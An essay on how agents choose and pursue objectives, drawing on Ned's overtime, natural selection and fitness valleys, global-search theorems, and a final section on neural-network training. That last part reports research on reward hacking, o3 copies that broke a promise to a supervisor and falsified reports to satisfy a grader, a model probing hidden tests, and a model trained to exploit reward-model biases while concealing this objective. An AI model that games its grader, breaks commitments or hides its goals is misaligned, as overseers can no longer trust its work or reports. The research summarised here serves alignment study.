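A rocket locked on to a target keeps checking and correcting its course, without calculating how bad it would be to miss to the left. Ngo thinks this kind of steering makes most sense near the goal. The head of a company can steer it by small corrections, but a school student who hopes to run a company must first choose between very different plans, based on how likely each is to succeed.

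Ngo suggests that people make that choice by steering too, although it seems to call for a ranking. They have ideas about who they are, such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful", and choose plans that keep those ideas true. He adds that they avoid evidence against these ideas, which is a serious drawback when the ideas guide large decisions.

Ngo describes his proposal as fairly inchoate, but it fits skilled work well. It is less helpful when an agent can't achieve everything in its ideal. If the architect has only enough money left to finish either the spire or the roof, her ideal includes both and gives her no reason to prefer one. Her idea of herself won't help much if a great architect would build the spire and a considerate one would finish the roof to keep the congregation dry. One reader commented that a partial ranking can sometimes be derived from a goal-model. That seems right,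 since the architect compares a new arch with the old one whenever she rebuilds it, but she hasn't had similar practice comparing spires with roofs.

### Choosing without a scale

The best argument for a single scale is that people make trade-offs whether or not they compare their aims. An architect who leaves part of a cathedral unfinished has made a trade-off, whichever part it is. People who refuse to compare work with family, or money with safety, still divide their time and money in ways that trade one for the other, but they don't examine how much of one they give up for the other.

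Railton describes Ned, who tries to earn as much as he can because he has expensive tastes, a second marriage and children who will soon go to college. Suppose Ned refuses to put a price on an evening with his children. On Monday he turns down two hours of overtime at $60 an hour to be with them, and on Thursday he accepts two hours at $25. If one evening is as good as another for the family, working on Monday and staying home on Thursday would have given him the same time with his children and $70 more. As with Robert's hospital budget, using one price throughout, say $80 an evening, would have prevented the waste.

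Rawls objects that an economist's utility function only records what a person has decided and doesn't help him decide. He is right that Ned can't look up the $80 in such a function. Writing down a figure still helps, because Ned can then ask whether he believes it, and his wife can tell him it is absurd. But this argument doesn't support a complete scale, because Ned needs only a rough rate for evenings and overtime, which he can set without deciding how much friendship is worth a given amount of beauty.

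### A wrong aim pursued consistently

Railton uses Ned to show that one large aim need not crowd out a person's other motives, since Ned can try to earn as much as possible and still be doing it for his children. But suppose that he forgets what the money was for and keeps the aim. Let h be his weekly hours of overtime, and suppose that the good they do his family is

2h − h² ÷ 20.

Ned's first hours of overtime pay for things his family needs, but during later hours his absence hurts them more than the extra money helps. The best choice is 20 hours, which has a net value of 20 to the family. If Ned cares only about money, he works all 50 hours that his employer offers, for a net value of −25, which is worse for his family than no overtime.

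Now suppose he has no single aim. In half the weeks he worries about money and works 30 hours, which is worth 15. In the other half he misses his children and works only 5, which is worth 8.75. He averages about 12. He is inconsistent and does less well than he could, but neither want lasts long enough to take him to 50 hours. Tiredness and boredom would also help keep him from working that much, even though they have nothing to do with his children's welfare.

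If Ned had the right aim, consistency would raise the result from 12 to 20, so consistency is worth having when a person has good reason to trust the aim. Having several wants also protects people only when those wants conflict, and sometimes they don't. For example, a drinker's thirst, habits and friends may all lead him to the same bar.

The consistent Ned is in a worse position to discover his error. He has learned to treat missing his children as a temptation, although it is his best evidence that something is wrong. It will not help him to ask, as the tennis player does, whether he would change his ways if they served his aim badly, because they serve it very well. He needs to ask whether the money is still doing his children any good, and he will ask that only if he still cares about them for their own sake.

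## Natural selection and what can be learned from slopes alone

Ned could refuse overtime for a month, giving up the extra pay, to see whether his family was happier. Natural selection has shaped every living thing without ever favoring a harmful change because it would lead to a later gain. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster (1979) considers this a basic difference between biological adaptation and human choice.

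### A machine that cannot wait

Elster describes a population of organisms as a machine that receives mutations in random order. A mutation is no more likely to occur because it would benefit an organism, just as breaking a typesetter's glasses produces more misprints but not more of the misprints that correct an author's errors. Each mutation is small, typically a change to one letter of the genetic code. If the first organism to carry a mutation leaves more descendants because of it, the mutation spreads until every organism has it, which means the machine has accepted it. Otherwise the machine rejects it.

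Each time the machine accepts a mutation, its criteria change, because the effect of a gene depends on the other genes. The machine stops when no single mutation would be an improvement. It has then reached a local optimum, and which one can depend on the order in which the mutations occurred.

According to Elster, natural selection cannot wait, that is, reject one improvement in order to accept a greater one later. Suppose form B of a protein is better than form A, and form C is better than B. A single mutation can turn A into B or C, but cannot turn B into C. If B occurs first, it spreads, and the population can no longer reach C.

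Natural selection also cannot follow an indirect strategy, in which a change for the worse makes a greater improvement possible. Suppose B is worse than A, C is better than both, and the only route from A to C goes through B. B dies out whenever it occurs, so the population never reaches C.

People do both. An investor spends less now so that she can spend more later. A patent system slows the spread of each invention so that more inventions will be made. Elster borrows a phrase from Leibniz, *reculer pour mieux sauter*, which means stepping back to jump further. Leibniz compared our appetites to a stone that falls straight towards the centre of the earth and breaks on a rock, when it would have got closer by going round the rock.

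Elster allows that selection sometimes reaches a global maximum and that people often don't. But he claims that, without special evidence, we may assume that small changes to an organism would make it worse, but not that large ones would. He thinks we may also assume that people can find the global maximum, so only their failures need explaining.

The assumption about people seems too generous, because being able to step back helps only someone who has some idea of what she would gain by it. The 17 volunteers at the two keys could have accepted a wait two seconds longer, but none of them found the best plan.

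### Four gene combinations and a valley

Suppose two genes each come in two forms, a or A and b or B. The *fitness* of a combination is the average number of offspring it leaves, compared with ab:

| Combination | Fitness |
|---|---|
| ab | 1.00 |
| Ab | 0.95 |
| aB | 0.95 |
| AB | 1.10 |

This can happen when two parts of a protein have to fit together, so that changing either part alone does harm. Suppose every organism starts as ab and reproduces by copying itself. An Ab or aB leaves 5 per cent fewer offspring than its neighbours, so its descendants' share of the population halves about every 14 generations. Elster's machine therefore stays at ab for ever, although AB would be 10 per cent better. Biologists call the low ground between ab and AB a *fitness valley*.

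Real populations can cross valleys, in ways that depend on their size. In a small population, a harmful mutation can take over by luck. According to *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019), this becomes a real possibility when population size multiplied by the loss of fitness is about 1, which here means about 20 organisms. By a standard approximation, a single Ab among 20 organisms has about a 1.6 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 5 per cent for a harmless mutation. Among 200 organisms, its chance is about 2 in 10 billion. Once every organism is Ab, a mutation to AB is an ordinary improvement.

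A large population can cross the valley without most of its members entering it. Suppose there are ten million organisms, and each gene mutates once in a million births. Selection keeps removing Ab and aB, but mutation keeps producing more, so about 400 of them are alive at any time. One of these produces an AB about every 2,500 generations. Most new ABs die out by chance while still rare, but about one in six survives and spreads. The crossing therefore takes about 14,000 generations on average. Biologists call this *stochastic tunnelling*. In a population of a trillion, about one organism in every generation would acquire both mutations at once.

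A population of 10,000 is much too large to enter the valley by chance, and tunnelling would take about 14 million generations. It could cross sooner if it were connected to small islands, as *Quantifying the role of population subdivision in evolution on rugged fitness landscapes* (2013) describes. One island's population may cross by chance, and a migrant can then bring AB to the rest.

A change in the environment can also help. If Ab had a fitness of 1.02 during a run of dry years, it could spread, and AB would still be one step uphill when the rain returned. But if the intermediates are at a disadvantage in every phase, they don't survive long enough for one phase to help the next. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) points out that the whole crossing has to happen within a single phase in that case.

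Large populations can even appear to wait. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* studies a population that can either take an easy improvement or cross a valley to a greater one. Suppose a different mutation would raise the fitness of ab to 1.04 at once. While that mutation is spreading, AB may arise and overtake it. This becomes less likely as the mutation spreads, because the advantage of AB over its neighbours falls from 10 per cent to less than 6.

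None of this gives a population foresight. Being one mutation away from AB does not make an Ab individual any fitter, and a small population is just as likely to drift by chance into a valley with no higher peak on the other side. Elster is right that selection cannot accept a loss of fitness now for the sake of a larger gain later, although populations sometimes lose fitness by chance and then evolve to a higher peak.

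### Whether selection climbs at all

Elster simplified his machine by leaving out mating, and also *frequency-dependent* selection, in which the fitness of a type depends on how common it is. With both left out, each combination of genes has a fixed fitness and selection climbs. (The machine's changing criteria don't alter this. B is harmful next to a and helpful next to A, but the four numbers in the table stay the same.)

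*Fitness maximization*, by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, reviews more realistic models. A population's average fitness reliably rises to a maximum if only one gene matters, organisms mate at random, types differ only in how well they survive, and fitness doesn't depend on how common each type is. If any of these conditions fails, the result is no longer guaranteed.

Mating can lower average fitness. Suppose half of a population is ab and half is AB, giving an average fitness of 1.05, and the two genes are on different chromosomes. Selection makes A and B more common, but when the survivors mate at random, about a quarter of their offspring are Ab or aB, and the average falls to about 1.03.

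Mating also makes the valley harder to cross. The first AB has to mate with an ab, and this mating separates A from B half the time. The first AB therefore leaves only 1.10 × 0.5 = 0.55 AB offspring on average, and its line dies out. AB can spread when rare only if the two genes are close enough on a chromosome that mating separates them less than about 9 per cent of the time. Birch cites P. A. P. Moran's 1964 two-gene model, in which average fitness falls and the population settles far from any peak.

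Frequency dependence causes more trouble. Imagine a wood in which some trees are short and others are tall. A tall tree gets more light but shades its neighbours. If x is the share of tall trees, suppose the fitnesses are

short: 1.2 − 0.3x

tall: 1.3 − 0.3x.

Tall trees are always 0.1 fitter than short ones, so they spread until every tree in the wood is tall. As they spread, average fitness falls from 1.2 to 1.0. Choosing the quicker of the two keys backfired in the same way.

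R. A. Fisher's *fundamental theorem of natural selection*, which he proved in 1930, seems to rule this out. It equates the rate of increase in average fitness with a kind of genetic variation in fitness, which can't be negative. But Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, explains that the theorem, read so that it is exactly true, covers only the part of the change that would have happened if each gene's average effect on fitness had stayed the same while the genes became more or less common.

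When half the trees are tall, the two fitnesses are 1.05 and 1.15. The variance is 0.0025, and dividing it by the average fitness of 1.10 gives Fisher's part of the change, a rise of about 0.0023. The share of tall trees rises to about 52.3 per cent in that generation. The extra shade lowers every tree's fitness by about 0.0068, so average fitness falls by about 0.0045.

The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested reading Fisher's part as what selection does in a constant environment. Birch replies that selection often cannot act in a constant environment, because it changes the environment by acting. In the wood, tall trees can't become more common without making it darker, so the calculated rise of 0.0023 never occurs.

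### No fixed height to climb

The share of tall trees in the wood rises in every generation. We could therefore draw a hill with the all-tall wood at the top, but its height would not measure how well the trees were doing. When a population has only two types, it is usually easy to find a quantity that selection increases, just as it was easy to find a ranking for two goods.

With three types, there may be no such quantity. Suppose red spreads in a population of blue, blue spreads in a population of green, and green spreads in a population of red. Starting from red, the population turns green, then blue, then red again. Selection favours each change, but no fixed height could have risen at every step, because the population ends where it began, as in the trading loop.

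Selection can also bring a population to rest at the bottom of a valley. For example, birds' beaks might evolve to suit medium-sized seeds because those are the most plentiful. Once every bird has a medium beak, competition for medium seeds may become so intense that a bird with a slightly larger or smaller beak does better. Birch describes models in which the population settles at such a minimum and then splits into groups that evolve in different directions.

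Selection might also maximize something in another sense. *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* (Paternotte, 2020) separates the idea that nature acts as a maximizer from the idea that individual organisms do. In the all-tall wood, a tree that grew short would have a fitness of 0.9 instead of 1.0. Each tree therefore does as well as it can given what the others do, although every tree would be better off if they were all short.

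Selection doesn't always achieve even this much. Birch says the outcome depends on which mutations occur, how genes combine, and whether the environment stays the same for long enough. He recommends looking for the conditions under which particular traits evolve towards a maximum, because he doubts that any general principle covers all traits.

Even if selection did maximize fitness, organisms would not have to aim at it. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, a blog post on self-control, gives the example of sex. People inherited a desire for sex, which led to children when there was no contraception. Someone who understands this can still use contraception without feeling conflicted or making a mistake by his own standard, because he inherited the desire, not the aim of leaving descendants. Fitness helps explain why people have their wants, but that doesn't make it the global objective behind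 them.

### Adding up slopes

A person's wants might still come from a fixed objective that she cannot observe. If they do, and she feels only the slope where she stands, she can learn something by keeping a record.

In the row of heights 1, 3, 2, 1, 4, 7 and 5, a climber who walks from the first place to the sixth feels changes of +2, −1, −1, +3 and +3. These add up to +6, so she knows that she is 6 higher than when she started. On smooth ground, the same calculation is an integral. If f is the height and ∇f is its gradient, then along any path from p to q,

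∫ ∇f · dr = f(q) − f(p).

Here dr is a small step along the path, and the dot product gives how much the ground rises over that step.

The sum doesn't give her actual height. She would have felt the same changes if the heights had been 101, 103, 102, 101, 104 and 107. She can still choose among the places she has visited, because she needs only the differences in height to rank them, but she can't know whether her life is good or only better than it was. Her record also contains nothing about the seventh place or the ground on either side of her path.

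Suppose a woman moves from a city to a suburb, then to a village, and then back to the city. She scores each new home against the one she is leaving. Because she ends up where she started, her scores should add up to zero, but they are +3, +2 and −1, which total +4.

If her scores are accurate, there are two explanations. Like the values of the man who traded tea and coffee, her comparisons may not come from any fixed ranking. Or they may have come from a ranking that changed during the circuit, perhaps because she had children and came to like the city more. She can't tell from one circuit which explanation is right.

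More circuits would help. If her ranking changed once and then stayed the same, a second circuit would add up to zero. If the total is +4 again, and −4 when she moves in the opposite order, her comparisons probably never fitted a ranking. She still couldn't be certain, because preferences that kept changing in step with her moves would produce the same totals. A total of zero wouldn't prove that she had a fixed ranking either, since some other circuit might not add up to zero.

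She also has to allow for errors in the scores. If each score could be wrong by 1, errors alone could add up to 3 over three moves, and to much more over a long circuit of small steps.

All of this assumes that she can feel how steep a slope is. If her wants give only a direction, a walk from the first place to the sixth is recorded only as "up, down, down, up, up". The heights 1, 3, 2, 1, 4 and 7 fit that record, but so do 10, 12, 5, 1, 2 and 3. In the first case she finishes 6 higher than she started, and in the second 7 lower. A circuit in which every step is up would still rule out a fixed ranking, as it did in the trading loop. She would learn nothing from a circuit with some steps up and others down.

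### The peak between the samples

A more careful explorer might measure both height and slope at every point she visits, use everything she has found to decide where to go next, and never stop. The mathematicians C. P. Stephens and W. Baritompa proved in 1998 that even she needs global information if she is to be sure of finding the highest point. Lovison, in *Global Search Perspectives for Multiobjective Optimization*, restates their theorem, which relies on several definitions:

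- The explorer follows a fixed procedure, in which each new point depends only on local information about the points already visited.
- *Local information* is anything that depends only on the ground at those points and immediately around them. It includes heights, slopes, the rates at which slopes change, and any calculation from these.
- The class of possible landscapes is *sufficiently rich*. This means that we can take any landscape in the class, choose any small region and any point inside it, and give that point whatever height we like without changing anything outside the region. The result must still belong to the class.
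- The procedure *sees* the global optimum if the points it visits close in on at least one highest point.

The theorem is that a procedure finds the global optimum of every landscape in such a class if and only if it searches everywhere on every landscape in the class, meaning that the points it visits come arbitrarily close to every point.

The proof starts with a landscape where the explorer never enters a certain small region. A second landscape is the same except for a very high peak inside that region. On the second landscape, she gets the same information at every point she visits, so she takes the same steps and misses the peak. Knowing the slopes doesn't help her, because the peak doesn't change the ground near any of those points.

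The theorem is about what a procedure can guarantee for all the landscapes in a class. A climber who starts on the right hill may reach the highest point in a few steps, but she has no assurance that her method would have worked on a different landscape. The theorem also allows an endless search to succeed, for example by using a finer and finer grid.

But a person has to stop searching at some point, and Törn notes in *Global Optimization* that without further assumptions they cannot judge how good their best point is. Lakshmanan (2024), in *Uncomputability of Global Optima for Nonconvex Functions in the Oracle Model*, argues that no program that can only get a function's values at chosen points can always stop with an answer close to the best. Getting the slopes at those points as well doesn't change this.

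Choosing points at random doesn't avoid the need to search everywhere. Serré, Kalogeratos and Vayatis (2025), in *A Unifying Framework for Global Optimization*, give a proof, which they checked by computer, about procedures that may use chance. In their version, the best height found approaches the true maximum on every landscape with limited slopes if and only if the samples eventually cover the whole space. ("Approaches" here means that the chance of a sizeable gap shrinks to zero.)

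### What one assumption adds

The explorer can do much better if she knows how steep the ground can get. Suppose her height is 10 and no slope anywhere is greater than 2. A point at distance 3 can be at most 2 × 3 = 6 higher, so nothing within that distance is higher than 16. If she has already found a point at height 17, she can ignore this whole area.

Two measurements give a tighter limit than one. Suppose she is searching a straight path and finds heights of 10 at position 0 and 12 at position 8. A point between them at position x can't be higher than 10 + 2x or 12 + 2(8 − x). These limits are equal at x = 4.5, so nothing on this stretch is higher than 19. If she measures the height at 4.5 and finds 11, the same calculation on each half brings the limit down to 15. She now knows that the height of 12 she found is at most 3 below the highest point on the path.

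To be sure of coming within 1 of the best, she could measure at nine places, spaced 1 apart from 0 to 8. But the number of places rises quickly if she can vary more than one thing. With nine places along each side, a square grid has 81 places and a ten-dimensional grid has about 3.5 billion. Someone deciding where to live, what work to do and whom to marry can vary far more than ten things, so she can't check everything even if she has a reliable limit on slopes.

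She needs to know the actual limit on the slope. Knowing only that some limit exists doesn't rule out a very steep hidden peak, because its slope is limited too. For this reason, Lovison includes landscapes with limited slopes among the sufficiently rich classes.

Lakshmanan considers another useful assumption, that an explorer knows the minimum size of the area from which climbing leads to the highest point. In the row of seven heights, climbing leads to the 7 from any of the last four places. An explorer who knew only that this stretch was at least four places long could start one climb from the first place and another from the fifth, and one of them would be sure to reach the top. To find out which one had, she would have to compare the two heights she had reached, 3 and 7, or add up the slopes between them.

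None of these assumptions follows from the slopes she has felt. Even if the steepest slope so far was 2, there could still be a cliff ahead. Some search programs estimate the limit on steepness from the slopes between the points they have measured, but if the estimate is too low, the program can rule out the place it is looking for.

So the limit has to come partly from knowing what kind of thing one is dealing with. A cook can safely assume that a few more grains of salt will barely change a soup, but a single glass of wine might do serious harm to a man who has been sober for ten years.

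## Neural networks trained on an objective they are not told

During training, a separate program calculates the slope of the objective and uses it to change the neural network's weights. The network doesn't detect the slope or make the change itself, whereas a climber feels the slope and takes her own steps.

### One training step

Imagine a tiny network that controls a character in a video game. It has two inputs. One of them, c, is 1 when a coin lies to the character's right and −1 when it lies to the left. The other is always 1. The network multiplies the inputs by two numbers, called *weights*, and adds the results:

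score = w₁c + w₂.

The character runs right if the score is positive and left if it is negative. The engineer wants the character to collect the coin. The coin is on the right in all her training levels, so she sets the correct score at 1 and measures the error as (1 − score)².

If the weights start at 0.1 and 0.5, the score is 0.6 and the error is 0.16. The training program calculates how fast the error changes as each weight increases, which is −2 × (1 − 0.6) = −0.8 for both. With a step size of 0.1, it adds 0.08 to each weight, making them 0.18 and 0.58, and the error falls to about 0.06. After many more steps, the weights settle at 0.3 and 0.7, where the score is 1 and the error is 0.

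The network's only inputs were c and 1. The correct score, the error and the slope existed only in the training program. So the training program does the optimizing, and the network's weights are the point it has reached so far. Training has changed those weights in a way that reduces the error, but nothing in the network has to represent the error.

If the coin is moved to the left, the score is −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4, and the character runs right, away from the coin. If the weights had started at 0.5 and 0.1, training would have taken them to 0.7 and 0.3, and the character would have run left and collected the coin. Both networks have the lowest possible error on the training levels, so neither is stuck at a local optimum. The training levels don't show which of the two networks the engineer wanted.

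The same thing has happened in real systems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites 2022 experiments in which an agent learned to run rightward through a level instead of collecting the coin that earned the reward. It also mentions a 2018 program meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays that learned to recognize which hospital had taken the image.

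### Whether reward becomes the goal

In reinforcement learning, the training program has no correct answer to compare with the network's output. It lets the network act, and then changes the weights so that acts followed by a high reward become more likely in similar situations. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a network trained this way does not necessarily want reward.

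Turner argues that a reward is an event that changes a network, not a statement of what the network values. If a robot gets a reward for picking up trash, training strengthens whatever in the network led to that act, such as recognizing trash, approaching it and putting it away. None of this has to involve the reward. He therefore expects that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake.

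The argument assumes that training strengthens whatever was already active in the network when the reward arrived. That fits a robot that starts with no information about rewards. But a large language model has been trained on a great deal of text about rewards and graders (the automatic processes that score a model's answers) before reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore already have some tendency to work out what the grader rewards, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen.

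A general tendency to follow graders can also earn more reward. Suppose a grader makes a mistake on one task in ten, rejecting the right answer and accepting a wrong one. A network that always does the task properly earns nine rewards in ten tasks, while one that produces whatever the grader accepts earns ten. But a network might earn the extra reward through a simple habit, such as switching off difficult tests in programming tasks, without any general tendency to follow graders.

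Turner's view would be doubtful if ordinary training produced a network that, across many kinds of situation, pursued the reward instead of the task whenever the two required different actions. The network's behaviour on tasks with a reliable grader is no evidence either way, because there the same actions complete the task and earn the reward.

### Whether training produces a single goal

Turner's essay is about what a trained network would value. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, Nostalgebraist asks why we should assume it would have one fixed goal. Writers on AI risk often imagine an advanced system as a set of abilities inside an outer loop, or "wrapper", that uses them all for one unchanging purpose.

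Nostalgebraist mainly argues that a system's competence comes from its abilities, not its final aim. Having an aim such as making as many paperclips as possible doesn't give a system the skill to win at chess, and a system that can play chess could use that skill for many different aims. People can work out that a chess move would help them win a tournament prize, that the prize would pay for a rented car, and that they could drive the car to buy milk, all without a wrapper (a fixed goal that all their abilities serve). A system that already had a fixed goal would have a reason to protect it, but this doesn't explain how it got the goal.

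Humans show that a mind can be very capable without a wrapper, but training might still produce one. Nostalgebraist's doubt would be much weaker if training on harder and more varied tasks kept turning systems with changeable goals into systems with one fixed goal.

Training makes whichever small change improves performance now, and it stops changing the network once there is no error to correct. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, by Thane Ruthenis, argues that if the situations are varied enough, any substitute for the rewarded goal will fail in at least one of them, and training will then correct it. In the coin game, for example, if the engineer adds levels with the coin on the left and a correct score of −1, the only weights with zero error on all levels are 1 and 0, and with those weights the network always goes to the coin. Ruthenis adds that training would also remove any other goals,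 because they would waste resources in situations where the agent has none to spare.

A longer essay by Ruthenis, *Value Formation*, describes how this might happen in stages. Training first builds rules of thumb for particular situations. Later it builds a general ability to plan, but it can't point that ability directly at the reward. Bypassing the rules of thumb would lose the information in them and make performance worse for a time, and training, like natural selection, doesn't favor changes that do that. So the rules of thumb direct the planning, and the planner gradually works out what each of them achieves. Combining them into one objective then helps, because conflicting rules undo each other's work and consulting them one at a time is slow. The combined objective may resemble the one that training rewards without matching it, and Ruthenis allows that the process can stop halfway,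 as it has in people.

A critic in the discussion of *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* objects that training can't distinguish a goal from something that always accompanies it. If the coin glitters in every level, varying its position won't separate a network that seeks coins from one that seeks glitter. A network with quite different aims could also earn full reward by working out what training rewards and doing it for as long as that was useful. The critic adds that the argument risks becoming empty if its defenders can say, whenever training fails to produce the rewarded goal, that the training wasn't varied enough. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance how much variety is enough.

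The step towards a single objective is also doubtful. Conflicts between rules are a reason to settle those conflicts, which may take much less than one standard for everything. For example, the people who lost money to traders only changed how they priced or traded a few bets.

Another argument for goals is based on long tasks. A system that builds a bridge or runs a business will meet obstacles that nobody foresaw. It can succeed only if it returns to its target after each one, and from the outside this looks like wanting something. On this argument, the target need not be the one the engineers trained for. The argument is convincing about persistence, though a system that finished long tasks while abandoning its target at every setback would refute it, if such a system is possible. But a courier who delivers every parcel despite road closures can have a new target each morning. Success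 at long tasks requires an aim that lasts as long as the task, but it doesn't require one objective that ranks everything.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to test whether a model follows its grader. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Here, "believes" means only that the model answers and acts as if something were true. They wanted to change that belief and see whether the behaviour changed too.

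The researchers trained the models further on invented memos, articles and transcripts rather than stating the grader's preference in the instructions, because models may treat such a statement as false or recognize it as a test. Some documents described the grader as favouring one style of code, such as double quotation marks, and others described the company's leadership as favouring the opposite style. A second copy of the model was trained on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy was trained on about 9,000 documents, none of which described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

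The design requires the grader's preference to conflict with the leadership's. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the other parties shared it. Behavior aimed at pleasing users would then have looked the same as behavior aimed at pleasing the grader.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a different known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three models. On three other sets of tasks, it was right about two of them, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

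They then tested copies of o3, an OpenAI model, saved at four stages of its training. These copies had gone through reinforcement learning for ability but no safety training. As training progressed, the models sided more often with the grader against every other party, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on some programming tasks and uncertain on others.

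The most striking test involved a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of runs in which it did so:

| Copy of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

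In each column the documents gave the leadership the opposite preference. The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, showed the same pattern.

This is the best evidence so far against a confident reading of Turner. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, the late copy usually gave up the task, so it wasn't simply trying to finish the task. But the result doesn't establish that reward was its main goal, because Højmark and colleagues' measure can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given kind of task, since a model might think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

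The trend partly supports Ruthenis. Programming tasks can differ in almost every respect, but a grader decides the reward in all of them, so following the grader always works as a strategy. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to favour it. More variety corrected the network that always ran right, because an engineer can move the coin to the left, but it wouldn't correct this strategy, because no training task can reward what its own grader rejects.

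Other models have also tried to find the standard they have to meet. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which the intermediate submissions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol included code that would reveal information about hidden tests.

### Reading about training

A language model's training data includes many descriptions of how companies train language models. If the model outputs a statement that its training rewarded helpful answers, it may be repeating those descriptions. Similarly, a person can learn from a book that natural selection shaped her appetite, though she never felt it happen.

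A model can pick up beliefs about its grader from documents, even invented ones. In one run, the late copy of o3 reasoned that it knew "from training details" that graders reward single quotation marks, and it used them throughout its code. That belief came from documents that Højmark and colleagues had made up. Accurate documents would have given a model accurate beliefs, but those would also have come from reading.

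*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that models can produce plausible descriptions of their own states without examining them, because their training text includes people describing their own thoughts. To test whether a report reflects what is happening inside a model, an experimenter needs to know the right answer independently, and that answer must not be available in any text the model has processed.

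### Reporting preferences that nobody wrote down

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, came close to meeting both requirements. They trained models to choose on behalf of 100 invented customers. One was Gregor Samsa, who was buying a washing machine. Each customer had five random weights, one for each feature of the product, such as noise or price. If pᵢ is the weight on feature i, and xᵢ is how high the product scores on that feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, the value of the product to the customer is

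U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅.

Training scored each choice by whether the model picked the product with the higher U. The weights never appeared in the training text, and because they were random, the model couldn't infer them from common sense about washing machines. Atkinson and colleagues then used a model's choices to estimate the weights it was acting on. They also asked it what the weights were, in separate conversations where it couldn't see those choices.

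For a model with 32 billion parameters, they calculated two correlations at two stages of training. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no relation.)

| Stage | Choices compared with the true weights | Reports compared with choices |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| After 3,000 steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier stage the model acted on the weights fairly well but could hardly report them. It later became good at reporting them, although training had never scored its reports. In an experiment with models of several sizes, the smaller ones also learned to choose well, but their reports didn't improve in this way. Two of them tended to report the opposite of how they chose.

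Where a network stored its preferences seems to have affected how well it could report them. A network processes its input in a series of layers, and the model that reported well stored the learned preferences five or six layers earlier than the one that reported badly. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the parts of the network that produce descriptions can use only preferences that are stored early enough. They tested this on a smaller, 40-layer model that had learned to choose well but not to report its preferences. Its reports became markedly better when they let training change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

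They also compared which parts of a network contributed to choosing and which to reporting. Across 32 pairs of models, the overlap averaged 0.34 for those with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. This suggests that accurate reports draw on some of the same stored information as the choices, and it's hard to see how such reports could have come from reading.

A network's output can sometimes describe what it was scored on in training, even though nobody gave it that information. But the network here produced five numbers for one customer, in answer to a question that listed the features. Someone asking about a model's overall objective would not have such a list to include in the question.

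### Whether such reports are introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A report must depend on the model's internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. It must also come from a representation *of* those states, because every answer a model gives depends on its internal states somehow.

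Singh and colleagues used the first condition to re-examine experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own internal activity. A simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the models. When they scrambled the labels so that the input no longer predicted them, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

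Other experiments add the pattern for some concept to a model's internal activity and test whether the model notices. Anthropic's Claude models had sometimes noticed. Singh and colleagues tried this with four openly available models and added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported tampering in that condition too, even after being told to distinguish the two cases. They seem to have detected something unusual but not what caused it.

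Singh and colleagues accept that training on random preferences has strong controls against guessing from the input. But they note that accurate reports of such preferences may come from stored knowledge about oneself, without any monitoring of the choice as it happens. Stored knowledge would be enough for an agent trying to learn its objective, just as a person who knows that she always picks the quieter machine doesn't need to watch herself pick it.

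### A hidden objective that a model doesn't name

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models have some access to behaviours they have learned. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites that finding but adds that models' reports about themselves are often unreliable. To improve these reports, the researchers gave known habits, such as playing down fire risks, to hundreds of copies of a model. They then trained one small add-on, an *adapter*, that made each copy describe its own habit. Afterwards they attached the adapter to models with habits that were not in its training.

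The adapter correctly described the hidden behaviour at least once for 50 of 56 models trained to hide a troubling behaviour. It also raised false alarms. When Shenoy and colleagues looked for models that deliberately underperform, the adapter reported something like this in 33 per cent of answers from two models that did so and in about 16 per cent of answers from models that didn't.

Their hardest case was a copy of a model that Marks and colleagues described in 2025. It had been trained to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit the biases of a *reward model*, a program that scores answers during training. It had learned dozens of separate behaviours that served this objective, partly by reading invented documents about the biases, and was then trained not to disclose them. So its silence was not evidence that it lacked the information, and anything it did disclose might have come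 from the documents.

Without the adapter, the model reported 2 of 52 behaviours. With it, the model reported 16 across 100 general questions. One of these had not been trained into the model directly, and the model had apparently picked it up by generalizing from the others. The model never said that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model, though someone who read all 16 reports might have guessed this. The adapter had learned to describe one habit per model, so it may have been bad at naming what many habits had in common.

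## How people find out what they want

The researchers had trained the hidden objective into their network, so they knew what it was even though the network's output failed to name it. Nobody has a training record that shows what a person wants, and people are often unsure themselves. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that many people would settle for seeming just, but that nobody is content with what only seems good. He says every soul does everything for the sake of the good, "with an intuition of its reality, but yet baffled", and can't form the stable beliefs about it that it has about other things.

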